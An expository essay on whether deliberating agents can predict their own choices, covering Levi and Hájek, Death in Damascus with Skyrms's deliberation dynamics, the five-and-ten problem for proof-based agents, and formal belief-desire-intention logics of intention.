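The planner with the two levers predicts what each lever will bring but has no belief about which one it will press. People usually have beliefs about what they will do. A woman who ordered red wine on her last ten visits to a restaurant has good evidence that she will order it tonight, even while she is still reading the wine list. But if she is sure of it, she seems to have nothing left to decide. Hobbes held that a person stops deliberating about an action once he thinks it impossible, and ordering white may look impossible to someone who is certain she will order red.

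### Betting on one's own act

The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this worry in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." The weak version of the claim is that someone who is choosing can't be certain which option she will take. The strong version is that she shouldn't give her options any probabilities, not even 60% for red. Levi defends both in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Wolfgang Spohn had defended the strong version in 1977, when he wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Alan Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

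Levi's main argument relies on a common measure of belief, the highest price a person would pay for a bet. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain. Suppose red wine is worth $5 to the woman and white $3, and a friend offers her a bet that returns $1 if she orders red. At any price below $1, she can buy the bet, order red and make a profit. Her highest price is therefore $1, so by this measure she is certain that she will order red. By the weak version of the claim, red is then her only option. The same would happen whenever she preferred one option to another, so the rules of rational choice would never exclude any option. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has a probability for her own order.

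Spohn's argument is slightly different. Suppose the friend offers a bet on white instead. Ordering white costs the woman $2 in enjoyment, so she will take the bet and order white if the bet gains her more than $2. She could pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $3, or $27.50 for one that returns $30. Either gains her $2.50, so she finds them equally attractive. If these were bets on rain, the cheaper one would make sense for anyone who thought rain more than 17% likely, but the expensive one only for someone who was at least 92% sure. The odds a person accepts normally reveal what she believes, but here the odds make no difference. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on one's own present act only adds a reward to one of the options.

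These calculations are correct, but they show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief, because a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone promised him a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about the money, and his confidence would drop. Wlodek Rabinowicz had criticised the betting argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, and James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, held that probabilities for one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. Levi replied that his conclusion had always depended on equating probabilities with betting rates. He allowed that a deliberating agent could have such probabilities, but called them a "useless epiphenomenon". So the betting argument doesn't establish that the woman has no opinion about what she will order.

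Hájek also denies that an agent who is certain what she will do has only one option. The woman may be certain that she will order the better wine without yet knowing which wine that is, and she deliberates to find out. Once she knows, she can still order the other one. Hájek's argument seems right for any agent that takes time to think. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once, but such an agent would not need to deliberate.

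The remaining objection is that these probabilities are useless. Spohn argued that an agent chooses the act it likes most, however likely it thought that act beforehand. Hájek points to theories that do use them, such as Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which values an act by how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs it. This won't persuade Levi, who rejects Jeffrey's theory because it uses them. Hájek's ordinary examples are more convincing. A man is torn between jobs at two universities when one dean raises her offer by $10,000. He would naturally think that he is now more likely to go there, although he is still deliberating. Another man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. A rule against assigning a probability to his own choice would therefore also prevent him from assigning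 one to her worrying.

Joyce partly agrees with both sides. Like Levi, he thinks "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, so he excludes an act's probability when calculating its value. He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. The woman's last ten orders give the waiter a reason to expect red, but she needn't expect it herself. Yet he thinks that agents do have beliefs about what they will decide, and that these beliefs help to cause what they do. Liu and Price conclude that the dispute is largely about words. Joyce treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, while Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting approach in the 1920s, distinguished discovering that something is true from making it true, and associated beliefs with the first and intentions with the second.

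All of them limit the point to the choice the agent is making now. Whether the woman will keep a resolution to give up wine next month is an ordinary question of fact, and her past record is evidence about it.

Katia Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. She describes the general idea as a claim about evidence, that it is irrational for a deliberating agent to take account of predictions about what she is likely to do. This claim could be true even though the betting argument fails, since it allows an agent to assign probabilities to her own choices as long as she doesn't use them in deliberating. But in some choices an agent seems to need them.

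### Death in Damascus

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* recounts the best-known example, which comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and chosen to wait there, and he is never wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Whichever city he leans towards, Death is probably waiting there, so he would do better to choose the other.

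Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation for choices like this in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts and uses them to work out how good each act now looks. It then raises the probability of any act that looks better than average, which can alter how good the acts look, and repeats the process until nothing changes. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online calculator for the model, uses a rule known as Nash dynamics. The average value of the agent's present state is

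V = Σ P(A) · U(A)

where P(A) is the probability of act A and U(A) its expected utility. The amount by which an act beats this average is its covetability:

Cov(A) = max(U(A) − V, 0)

The new probability of each act is

new P(A) = (k · P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ Cov)

The constant k makes the agent cautious, since a higher k means smaller steps.

Suppose surviving is worth 10 to the man and the ride to Aleppo costs him 2. Let p be his probability for going to Aleppo, which is also his probability that Death is there. He can't affect where Death has already chosen to wait, so Aleppo is worth 8(1 − p) − 2p, or 8 − 10p, and Damascus is worth 10p. He starts fairly sure of staying, with p = 0.1, and k is 5. Aleppo is then worth 7 and Damascus 1, and the average is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. Aleppo is worth 5.4 more than the average, so the new p is (0.5 + 5.4) / (5 + 5.4), or 0.567.

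| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 56.7% | 2.33 | 5.67 | 3.77 |
| 2 | 41.1% | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 3.96 | 4.04 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 40.1% | 3.99 | 4.01 | 4.00 |

The man's confidence that he will go to Aleppo rises above 40%, then falls back and settles there. At 40%, both cities are worth 4, so he has no reason to shift towards either. He leans towards Damascus because of the cost of the ride. Without it, he would settle at 50%.

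In his lectures *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Eric Pacuit (2012) explains that all rules which "seek the good", by shifting probability only towards acts that beat the average, have the same resting points. But an agent may never reach one. With k = 2, the man overreacts at every step and ends up swinging for ever between about 25% and 65%. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports a complaint by Huttegger that an agent's preferences don't capture its tendency to rush or procrastinate. That is a fair criticism of the model as a theory of rational choice, but not as a description of deliberation, since people with the same preferences do deliberate at different speeds.

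In the accumulator models, the pull towards each option varies as attention shifts, while the underlying values stay fixed. Here the values themselves change, because the man learns from his own leaning where Death is likely to be. He treats the leaning as evidence about Death, not as a reason in itself to follow it, so this is hardly the bad reasoning that Joyce warned against. An agent who used Jeffrey's theory would avoid the problem by staying at home, because he would expect to die whichever option he chose and staying would save him the ride.

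### Whether the resting point is a decision

Skyrms's process can also end with the agent giving one act probability 1, which looks like a decision. It is less clear how to describe an agent whose probability for an act settles at 40%.

He might have settled on a lottery, such as a weighted coin, that gives him a 40% chance of riding to Aleppo. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes writes as if the resting point were only a set of beliefs about what one will do, with no mechanism for turning them into an act. On this reading, which Frank Arntzenius adopted in 2008, the man has formed an opinion about what he will do, but nothing yet determines where he will be tomorrow.

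Even a coin toss doesn't end the man's deliberation. Suppose the coin sends him to Aleppo and he becomes sure that he will go. He must then expect Death to be waiting there, so Aleppo is now worth −2 and Damascus 10, and he starts deliberating again. To stop, he has to treat the result as settled, as with the toss between Lisbon and Oslo. Nothing in the model makes him do this, because it contains only probabilities, values and a rule for changing them.

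Easy choices have a smaller version of the same gap. If the woman starts at 50% for red wine and k is 5, her probability rises to 58%, then 64%, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Hájek describes the process as ending when the probability is "virtually 1". A modeller therefore has to add a threshold at which the agent counts as having decided, as the accumulator models do for preference.

### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

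Velleman holds that an intention is a belief that helps to make itself true. If he is right, being certain about one's own act can amount to deciding on it. When the woman becomes certain in this way that she will order red, she is making the decision rather than predicting one she still has to make.

A belief that makes itself true isn't necessarily an intention. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake, but doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore adds that the person must hold the belief out of a desire for it to come true, and must represent it as a belief of this kind.

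Velleman uses this theory to explain the feeling of freedom. Before she orders, the woman could truthfully say "I'll have the red" or "I'll have the white", though the statements contradict each other. As Holton puts it in *Free Will XV*, she will be right whichever one she affirms. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Joyce builds it into a model much like Skyrms's, in which an agent's confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks, until she is certain.

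Grice's remark about licensed wishful thinking applies to Velleman's account, on which wanting to do something leads people to believe that they will do it. Joyce answers that wishful thinking is a mistake because wishing doesn't change the facts, whereas a belief that makes itself true does change them, so anyone who adopts it acquires evidence for it. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) defends the general principle that when believing something determines whether it is true, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true.

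This reply works for the belief once it is formed, but less well for forming it. Until the woman believes she will order red, she lacks the evidence that the belief will supply, so her evidence can't lead her to it. Velleman's defenders can say she takes no risk of error, since either belief would turn out true. Langton, whose worries the MIT notes list, asks whether people can form a belief this way at all. William James imagined a climber who has to leap across a gap and will succeed only if he is confident. The climber may know that confidence would be justified once he had it, and still be unable to summon it.

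The reply also covers less than a theory of intention needs. Joyce restricts epistemic freedom to acts that depend only on the agent's present decision, which excludes acts that will depend on later deliberation. The woman who books a dental appointment on Monday may believe that she will be in the chair on Thursday. But she could reconsider on Wednesday night, so her belief makes itself true only if something keeps her to the decision until then. Velleman answers that people want to make sense of what they do, which gives them a motive to act as they expect to. Whether that motive outweighs a fear of dental treatment is a question about psychology.

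The man in Damascus raises another difficulty. If he believed firmly enough that he would go to Aleppo, he would go, and the same is true of staying. But either belief would give him a reason to do the opposite. A belief can therefore be self-fulfilling without being stable, and a decision has to be stable enough for the agent to act on it.

### The five-and-ten problem

For an agent that reasons by formal proof, knowing its own choice can cause a worse problem than indecision. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of a simple universe that pays out whichever sum it takes.

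The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches long enough, it always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The system can therefore prove that conditional only for the sentences it can prove anyway. According to the journal Inference, this is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove the conditional for every sentence.

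In the argument below, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent, searching long enough, finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, a statement "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if it takes the ten it gets 0" is true as well.
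5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows both programs, so it can prove this conditional by going through steps 1 to 4 itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the five.

The limits on how long a real agent can search give it little protection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed.

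The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that taking it would pay nothing. The proof is correct, but its conclusion is true only because the agent rejects the ten. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the problem to an agent that will do something disastrous if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, this agent does the disastrous thing. Its mistake is to treat a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it, a stricter form of the reasoning that Joyce and Levi both reject.

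An agent that uses probabilities also has trouble if it is certain that it won't take the ten. To value taking the ten using Jeffrey's theory, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the ten, and calculating that means dividing zero by zero.

One fix is to have the agent search for proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action according to the first proof it finds. In the simple case it takes the ten, because the true consequences are very easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the universe's code to be harder to analyse without changing its behaviour, the spurious proof may be the shortest.

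Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding uncertainty may not remove the usual problem. No agent can be sure that its hardware works, but one that is 95% sure of its situation can still have the problem within that 95%. Uncertainty may also give the agent absurd expectations. In their example, an agent that nearly always takes the left path believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other terrible things would follow. It therefore keeps going left without ever considering what lies to the right.

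The agent could instead try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict, and learn what happens. But it would sometimes take the worse action, and it would learn only what follows from acting unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can tell what sort of person he is. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. If the applicant concluded that stealing was worthwhile and made it his policy, the interviewer would see that and turn him down.

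A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* mentions the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes the ten if it ever proves that it will take the five. The rule blocks the spurious proof. The agent can prove from the universe's code that taking the ten pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten pays 0, it could conclude that it won't take the ten, and the rule would make it take the ten at once. It would then have proved something false, which a sound reasoner can't do. In effect, the rule builds a form of Levi's weak claim into the agent, since the agent can't prove what it will do before it acts.

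However, the rule guards only against proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, so a brain scan would reveal its choice in advance. If the agent extended the rule to scans, it would take the five whenever a scan showed it was about to take the ten.

People don't seem to need any such rule. Someone who is offered the two bills knows she will take the ten, and can still see that taking the five would leave her with less. She may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but she doesn't conclude that the ten is worthless. Her ability to compare her options while certain of her choice counts against Levi's weak claim. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that people must be doing something here that "we don't yet understand".

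The planner with the two levers would also take the ten, because its model lists what each action leads to but not which action it will choose. Leaving the agent out of its own model is the simplest solution for most purposes. It fails when someone else is predicting the agent, as Death and the interviewer do, because the results of the agent's choice then depend partly on how it is disposed to choose.

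## Representing the decision as an intention

The man in Damascus can stop deliberating only if something marks one of his options as settled. A modeller can define that mark in terms of states the model already contains, such as beliefs and goals, or add it as a further state with its own rules. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, add it. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.)

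Both designs describe mental states using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Suppose the woman with the bad tooth doesn't know whether her dentist works on Fridays. The dentist works on Fridays in some of the worlds that fit her beliefs, but not in others. She believes whatever is true in all of these worlds, for example that the dentist works on Thursdays. Likewise, her goals are whatever is true in all the worlds she has chosen to aim for.

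### A goal that lasts

For Cohen and Levesque, a world is a single timeline of events from past to future. The worlds an agent aims for must be among those it believes possible. Under this condition, which they call realism, no agent has a goal it believes is impossible.

The main building block is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, which for a single agent comes to this:

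P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

Here p is a condition such as "the tooth is filled". LATER p means p is false now but will become true, and □¬p means p will never be true. In words, the woman has chosen that her tooth will be filled, she believes it isn't filled yet, and she won't give up the goal until she believes it has been filled or never will be.

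Hobbes's appetites have nothing like the third clause, since a stronger appetite can displace any of them at any time. The clause describes how long the woman's goal lasts, not a further state of her mind. Because each world is a single timeline, the clause concerns what she will in fact do. Suppose two women are in exactly the same state of mind on Monday, and on Wednesday one of them drops her goal on a whim. By the definition, only the other woman had a persistent goal on Monday. In the master's thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) accepts that agents may be wrong about their own commitments. Bramhall's objection that nobody could yet say "this is my will" applies here too.

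A persistent goal isn't yet an intention. Realism has the side effect that whatever an agent is sure will happen is also one of its goals, because it is true in every world the agent could aim for. Before dawn, the woman therefore has a persistent goal that the sun will rise. To get from a persistent goal to an intention, Cohen and Levesque bring in her own action:

INTEND(a) ≡ P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

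The question mark turns a belief into an instantaneous test, and the semicolon means "and then". So an agent intends an act if it has a persistent goal of having done the act immediately after believing that it was about to do it. The belief is there to exclude acts that the agent does without realising it.

Intending a result needs a longer definition, because people can bring about what they want by accident. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates the man so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Cohen and Levesque require the agent to believe, just beforehand, that he is about to do something that will bring about the result. They also require that what he then does is something he had accepted might bring it about. The nephew fails the second requirement,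 because he never considered an accident with a pedestrian. Davidson's climber fails too, if he had no thought of letting go at that moment. But a climber who believes he is about to let go, and whose nerves loosen his grip just before he does, seems to meet both requirements, because the definition doesn't require his belief to cause what happens in the right way.

A 1994 survey of agent theories lists seven conditions on intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. Three concern the roles he gave intentions in planning. Three more concern belief: agents must believe their intentions are possible, must not believe they will fail to carry them out, and in certain circumstances must believe they will succeed. The last is that agents need not intend every expected side effect of what they do intend.

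### Intending something for a reason

This definition is too strict, because it requires the woman who learns on Wednesday that her tooth is sound to keep her goal of having it filled. She doesn't believe that it has been filled, and she doesn't believe that it never will be, since dentists can fill healthy teeth.

Cohen and Levesque therefore also let an agent hold a goal relative to a background of beliefs and other intentions. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides, write this as an extra exit, q:

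PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ ((Bel p ∨ Bel G¬p ∨ q) Before ¬AGoal p)

AGoal p means that p is a goal the agent has yet to achieve, and G¬p means that p is false from now on. If q is "the tooth turns out to be sound", she can stay at home. The reason may also be someone else's intention, as when a man books a table only for as long as his friend intends to come. Cohen and Levesque use such cases to build a preliminary account of commitments between people.

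Herzig and Lorini describe q as an unspecified side condition. If q is "I no longer feel like it", the persistent goal lasts only as long as the appetite does, and Hobbes could accept the definition as it stands. If q can never be true, she has the tooth filled even if it turns out to be healthy. How much an intention adds to a want therefore depends on what counts as a reason for dropping it, which the logic leaves to the modeller.

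### Helmut Kohl on Everest

Cohen and Levesque proved that, under certain conditions, persistent goals come true. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. By definition, an agent with a persistent goal that p be true drops it only after coming to believe either that p is true or that p never will be. If the agent never comes to believe the second, it must eventually believe that p is true, and if its beliefs about p are always correct, p is true.

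The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that this argument doesn't require anyone to act. In a passage that Creel quotes, he imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. "He does not need to try; nor do I," Singh wrote, yet the argument implies that Kohl must reach the summit as long as Singh never becomes sure that Kohl won't get there and never wrongly believes that he has.

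The proof is valid, so one of its assumptions must be wrong. It assumes that every goal ends, but a man can hope for something all his life without either getting it or despairing of it. Creel replaces this with narrower assumptions. The main one is that someone who keeps a persistent goal, and doesn't come to think it impossible, will at some point have a plan that he believes he is about to carry out successfully. If he is right about the plan, the goal comes true. This still seems optimistic, since people can keep a goal for years without finding any way to reach it, but it no longer implies that Kohl gets up the mountain even if everyone stays at home.

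Singh also showed that, by the original definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal has to be for something the agent believes is false. A man who has just rung an alarm believes he has just rung it, so he can't have that as a persistent goal, and his second ring can't be intentional. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend acts for the sake of their outcomes, which differ each time, and conclude that nobody should intend an action for its own sake. A lumberjack wants each stroke to cut deeper than the last, and the second ring warns whoever is within earshot by then. This explains those cases, but a woman humming the same note twice may want nothing from the second note that she didn't get from the first.

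The third of Singh's problems arises when an agent has two things to do. Suppose a man intends to chop onions and then fry them, and also intends to phone his mother but hasn't decided when. If he phones her between chopping and frying, the sequence "chop, then fry" never happens without interruption, and he didn't believe when he started chopping that it was about to. On the account Singh criticizes, he therefore didn't carry out his intention, even though he chopped the onions and then fried them.

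Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak from strong intention. Someone weakly intends a result if he has a persistent goal of having done something that brings it about, whether or not he has a plan. He strongly intends it if he also believes that a particular plan is about to bring it about. The cook can have several weak intentions at once and turn each into a strong intention when its turn comes. This resembles Bratman's account of filling in plans later. One drawback, which Creel and colleagues acknowledge, is that Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention when he runs over the pedestrian.

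### What the dentist does

The case of the woman in the dental chair raises another difficulty. Cohen and Levesque define intentions by what the agent herself will have done, but the dentist fills her tooth. Herzig and Lorini credit Sadek with the objection that someone may intend a result and ask another person to bring it about.

They also find the definition too weak in another way, because it doesn't require a causal link between the act and the result. Under a simplified version of the definition, someone who eats breakfast just before sunrise intends the sunrise, because she has the persistent goal that it will be light and does something after which it is light.

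In their own proposal, an agent intends p if p is a goal it has yet to achieve and it believes that everyone else, including nature, won't bring about p without the agent. The woman can't intend the sun to rise, because it will rise whatever she does, but she can intend to have her tooth filled, because the dentist won't fill it unless she turns up.

Herzig and Lorini also treat every goal as a goal of coming to believe something, which rules out goals that an agent can never drop. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be planning a party for her without her believing that he is. She can never believe that she has achieved this goal, because she would have to believe both that he is planning a party and that she doesn't believe it. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, she can then never drop the goal unless she comes to think it impossible. Herzig and Lorini's change avoids this problem,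 but it also prevents the model from representing an ordinary wish to be surprised.

### Branching time

Rao and Georgeff avoid many of these problems by treating intention as a primitive instead of defining it. They give the agent a third set of worlds, in addition to the worlds it believes possible and those it aims for. The agent intends whatever is true in all the worlds of this third set.

In Rao and Georgeff's model, each world is a tree with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent can choose. This separates uncertainty from choice. If the woman doesn't know whether the dentist works on Fridays, she has two belief worlds. If she can go on Thursday or stay at home, both options are branches within the same world. Something is optional if it is true on at least one branch from the present moment, and inevitable if it is true on all of them. In their examples, it is optional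 that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually come to an end.

Deciding then consists of pruning branches. On Monday morning, each of the woman's belief worlds has branches on which she goes to the dentist on Thursday, goes next month, or never goes. When she makes the filling a goal, she cuts off the branches on which she never goes. When she books the appointment, she also cuts off those on which she goes next month, and the remaining branches, on which she goes on Thursday, form an intention world.

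Formally, every belief world must have a sub-world among the goal worlds, and every goal world must have one among the intention worlds. A sub-world is the same tree with some branches missing. Any option the agent intends is therefore one of her goals, and she believes it is open to her. She need not believe that she will take it, so Bratman can intend to stop at the bookshop while doubting that he will remember.

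Rao and Georgeff also mark whether an event succeeds or fails. A thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who stays at home end up in different situations, and the one who failed may have to change his plans. An agent that intends a single basic action will try to perform it, but whether it succeeds depends on the environment. If two actions are still open in its intention worlds, the agent can't act intentionally until it chooses between them. Rao and Georgeff suggest treating further deliberation as another action, as Russell and Wefald do, or letting the agent pick one of the intended actions arbitrarily, which avoids the deadlock of Buridan's ass.

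Whether the woman has an intention on Monday now depends only on her state of mind that day. The two women with identical states of mind both intend to go, and the one who later drops the plan on a whim has changed her intention. Separate rules govern how long an intention lasts, so the modeller can change them without redefining intention.

Rao and Georgeff cite Bratman's view that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Their logic fits that view but isn't evidence for it, because Sinhababu could use the same three sets of worlds and hold that a person's beliefs and desires always determine the intention set.

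### Intending the filling but not the pain

A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but it would be odd to say that she intends the pain. Few models of intention can separate the two without an ad hoc fix, because she feels pain in every world she considers possible where she has the filling.

Rao and Georgeff get the result because their condition requires every belief world to have a matching goal world, but doesn't require every goal world to match a belief world. The filling hurts in all the agent's belief worlds, and in the goal and intention worlds she gets by pruning them. But she may also have extra goal and intention worlds in which it doesn't hurt.

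| World | Filling | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Intention world pruned from what she believes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra intention world | Yes | No |

She intends only the filling, because only the filling is true in both rows. She can still act on her belief about the pain, and Rao and Georgeff suggest that she might decide to bring a strong painkiller.

The extra world is strange, since she is certain that nothing like it will happen. It seems to represent what she would settle for rather than what she has decided to do. The same device also gives her too much freedom, because it lets her intend the filling without intending to open her mouth, even though she is equally certain that the dentist can't fill her tooth unless she does. Opening her mouth is a means, which she has to plan for, while the pain is only a side effect. The logic treats both as accompaniments of the filling, so the modeller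 has to add the means separately.

The freedom applies to what she believes but not to what follows by logic, because agents in Rao and Georgeff's system intend every logical consequence of what they intend. If the woman intends to have her tooth filled, she also intends that either her tooth is filled or the surgery burns down. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this is a version of logical omniscience, a problem that affects most logics of this kind.

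They also argue that their logic handles side effects better than Cohen and Levesque's. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, they say, the woman must have a persistent goal of being in pain unless she might later stop believing that fillings hurt. But according to Creel's table, even someone who will always believe this need not have that goal.

Each is right about some cases, because whether a goal is persistent depends on what happens later. If the dentist retires and the woman becomes sure that she will never have the filling, she gives up the goal of having it and any goal of being in pain, although she doesn't believe that she will never be in pain. She therefore didn't keep the goal of pain as long as the definition requires, so it was never a persistent goal. But if everything goes to plan, the pain lies ahead in every world she aims for until she believes that it has arrived. The pain then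 meets all three clauses, provided she believed on Monday that she wasn't yet in pain from a filling. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, she lacks a persistent goal of pain only when the plan falls through, so Rao and Georgeff's complaint seems fair in the cases that matter most.

### The politician's poll

Pruning shows which options a decision leaves open, but not how an agent decides which branches to cut. Rao and Georgeff (1991) use decision theory to model that choice in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*.

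Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for his House seat again, which he is sure to keep, or run for the Senate, where he may lose. He could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it, so the branch where he retires appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds. Keeping his House seat is worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. Before deciding, he can commission an opinion poll on whether voters approve of the switch. He gives a favourable result a probability of 0.42.

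If his chance of winning the Senate race is w, running is worth

300w + 100(1 − w) = 100 + 200w

This exceeds 200 only if w is greater than one half. The poll helps only if it can move his chance of winning across that threshold.

Suppose his chance of winning the Senate race is 75% after a favourable poll and 25% after an unfavourable one. Without a poll, his chance is 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.46, so the Senate race is worth 192 and he should keep his House seat, which is worth 200. With a poll, he runs for the Senate if the result is favourable, which is worth 250, and otherwise keeps the House seat. This plan is worth 0.42 × 250 + 0.58 × 200 = 221, which is 21 more than keeping the House seat without a poll. The poll is worth up to 21 to him because it might change what he does, as the map might for the hiker.

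Decision theorists draw a problem like this as a tree with forks for Phil's choices and forks for chance events. Rao and Georgeff turn it into time trees by removing the chance forks. They make a copy of the tree for each combination of chance outcomes, give it the corresponding probability, and leave only Phil's choices as branches. With two possible poll results and two possible outcomes of a Senate race, Phil has four worlds.

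| World | Value of House seat | Value of Senate race | What he intends by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable poll, would win | 200 | 300 | Poll, then Senate |
| Favourable poll, would lose | 200 | 100 | Poll, then Senate |
| Unfavourable poll, would win | 200 | 300 | Poll, then House |
| Unfavourable poll, would lose | 200 | 100 | Poll, then House |

In the second world he keeps the Senate branch even though he would lose, and in the third he removes it even though he would win. He has to do this because he can learn from the poll which pair of worlds he is in, but not which of the two.

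Phil's intention in this table is conditional. He intends to run for the Senate if the poll is favourable and for the House if it isn't. A more cautious Phil might use the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of a Senate race is 100 and the House seat is certain to bring 200, so he stands for the House whatever the poll shows. His intention is then unconditional:

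INTEND(INEVITABLE(◇done(Rep)))

On every branch he has kept, he eventually stands for the House. The maximin rule doesn't settle whether to hold a poll, because a poll can't change his choice and costs him nothing. His intention worlds therefore include branches with and without a poll, and so form a partial plan of the kind Bratman describes.

Rao and Georgeff express Phil's conditional intention by saying it is inevitable that *eventually*, if he has held a poll and the answer was yes, he will eventually stand for the Senate. Read strictly, this is too weak, and the first "eventually" should be "always". In their logic, he "has held" a poll only at the moment just after it, so at any later moment the conditional is true whatever he does.

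They link deliberation and intention in a theorem. Suppose that a decision procedure d, such as maximin, picks a sequence of actions a as one of the best plans in a decision tree. Then, in the worlds that correspond to the tree,

INTEND_d(OPTIONAL(◇done(a)))

So the agent intends to keep open the option of eventually having done a. The intention needs the subscript because the same beliefs and values produce different intentions under different procedures. The proof relies on defining deliberation so that the intention worlds are the ones containing the best plans. The theorem therefore shows that a decision tree and a set of pruned worlds can represent the same decision, but not whether deliberation gives people a state of this kind.

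Still, Hobbes has trouble describing Phil's conditional plan. Before the poll, Phil has settled what he will do after each result, but one of those acts will never happen. The last appetite before an act can't be what settles Phil on it if the act never happens.

Rao and Georgeff derive all of Phil's goal worlds by pruning his belief worlds, so that probabilities and payoffs correspond. This removes the separation between beliefs and goals that their dentist example relies on. If the woman's goal worlds were all derived this way, filling would bring pain in each of them, and the pain would be one of her goals. They call these conditions very strong and say that they relax them elsewhere.

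### Deriving intentions from a ranking

Herzig and Lorini partly reproduce the effect of an intention using preferences alone. In their model, the agent has a set of preferred worlds among those it believes possible, with no degrees of preference. They show that the agent's goals then last without a clause about persistence.

Suppose the woman prefers the worlds in which her tooth gets filled, and on Tuesday it rains. She had allowed for rain in at least some of those worlds, so she drops any dry ones and moves the rest forward to Tuesday evening. The filling still lies ahead in all of them, so she still has the goal. She revises her goals only when something happens that she hadn't allowed for in any preferred world.

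This definition is neater than Cohen and Levesque's, and it makes the goal depend on her present state of mind. But the goal persists because of an axiom that Herzig and Lorini call "no forgetting", under which her preferences carry over from one moment to the next unless an event surprises her. Hobbes's wavering man violates this axiom, because he wants one thing at breakfast and another at lunch though nothing unexpected has happened. The definition therefore assumes much of the stability that an intention was supposed to provide.

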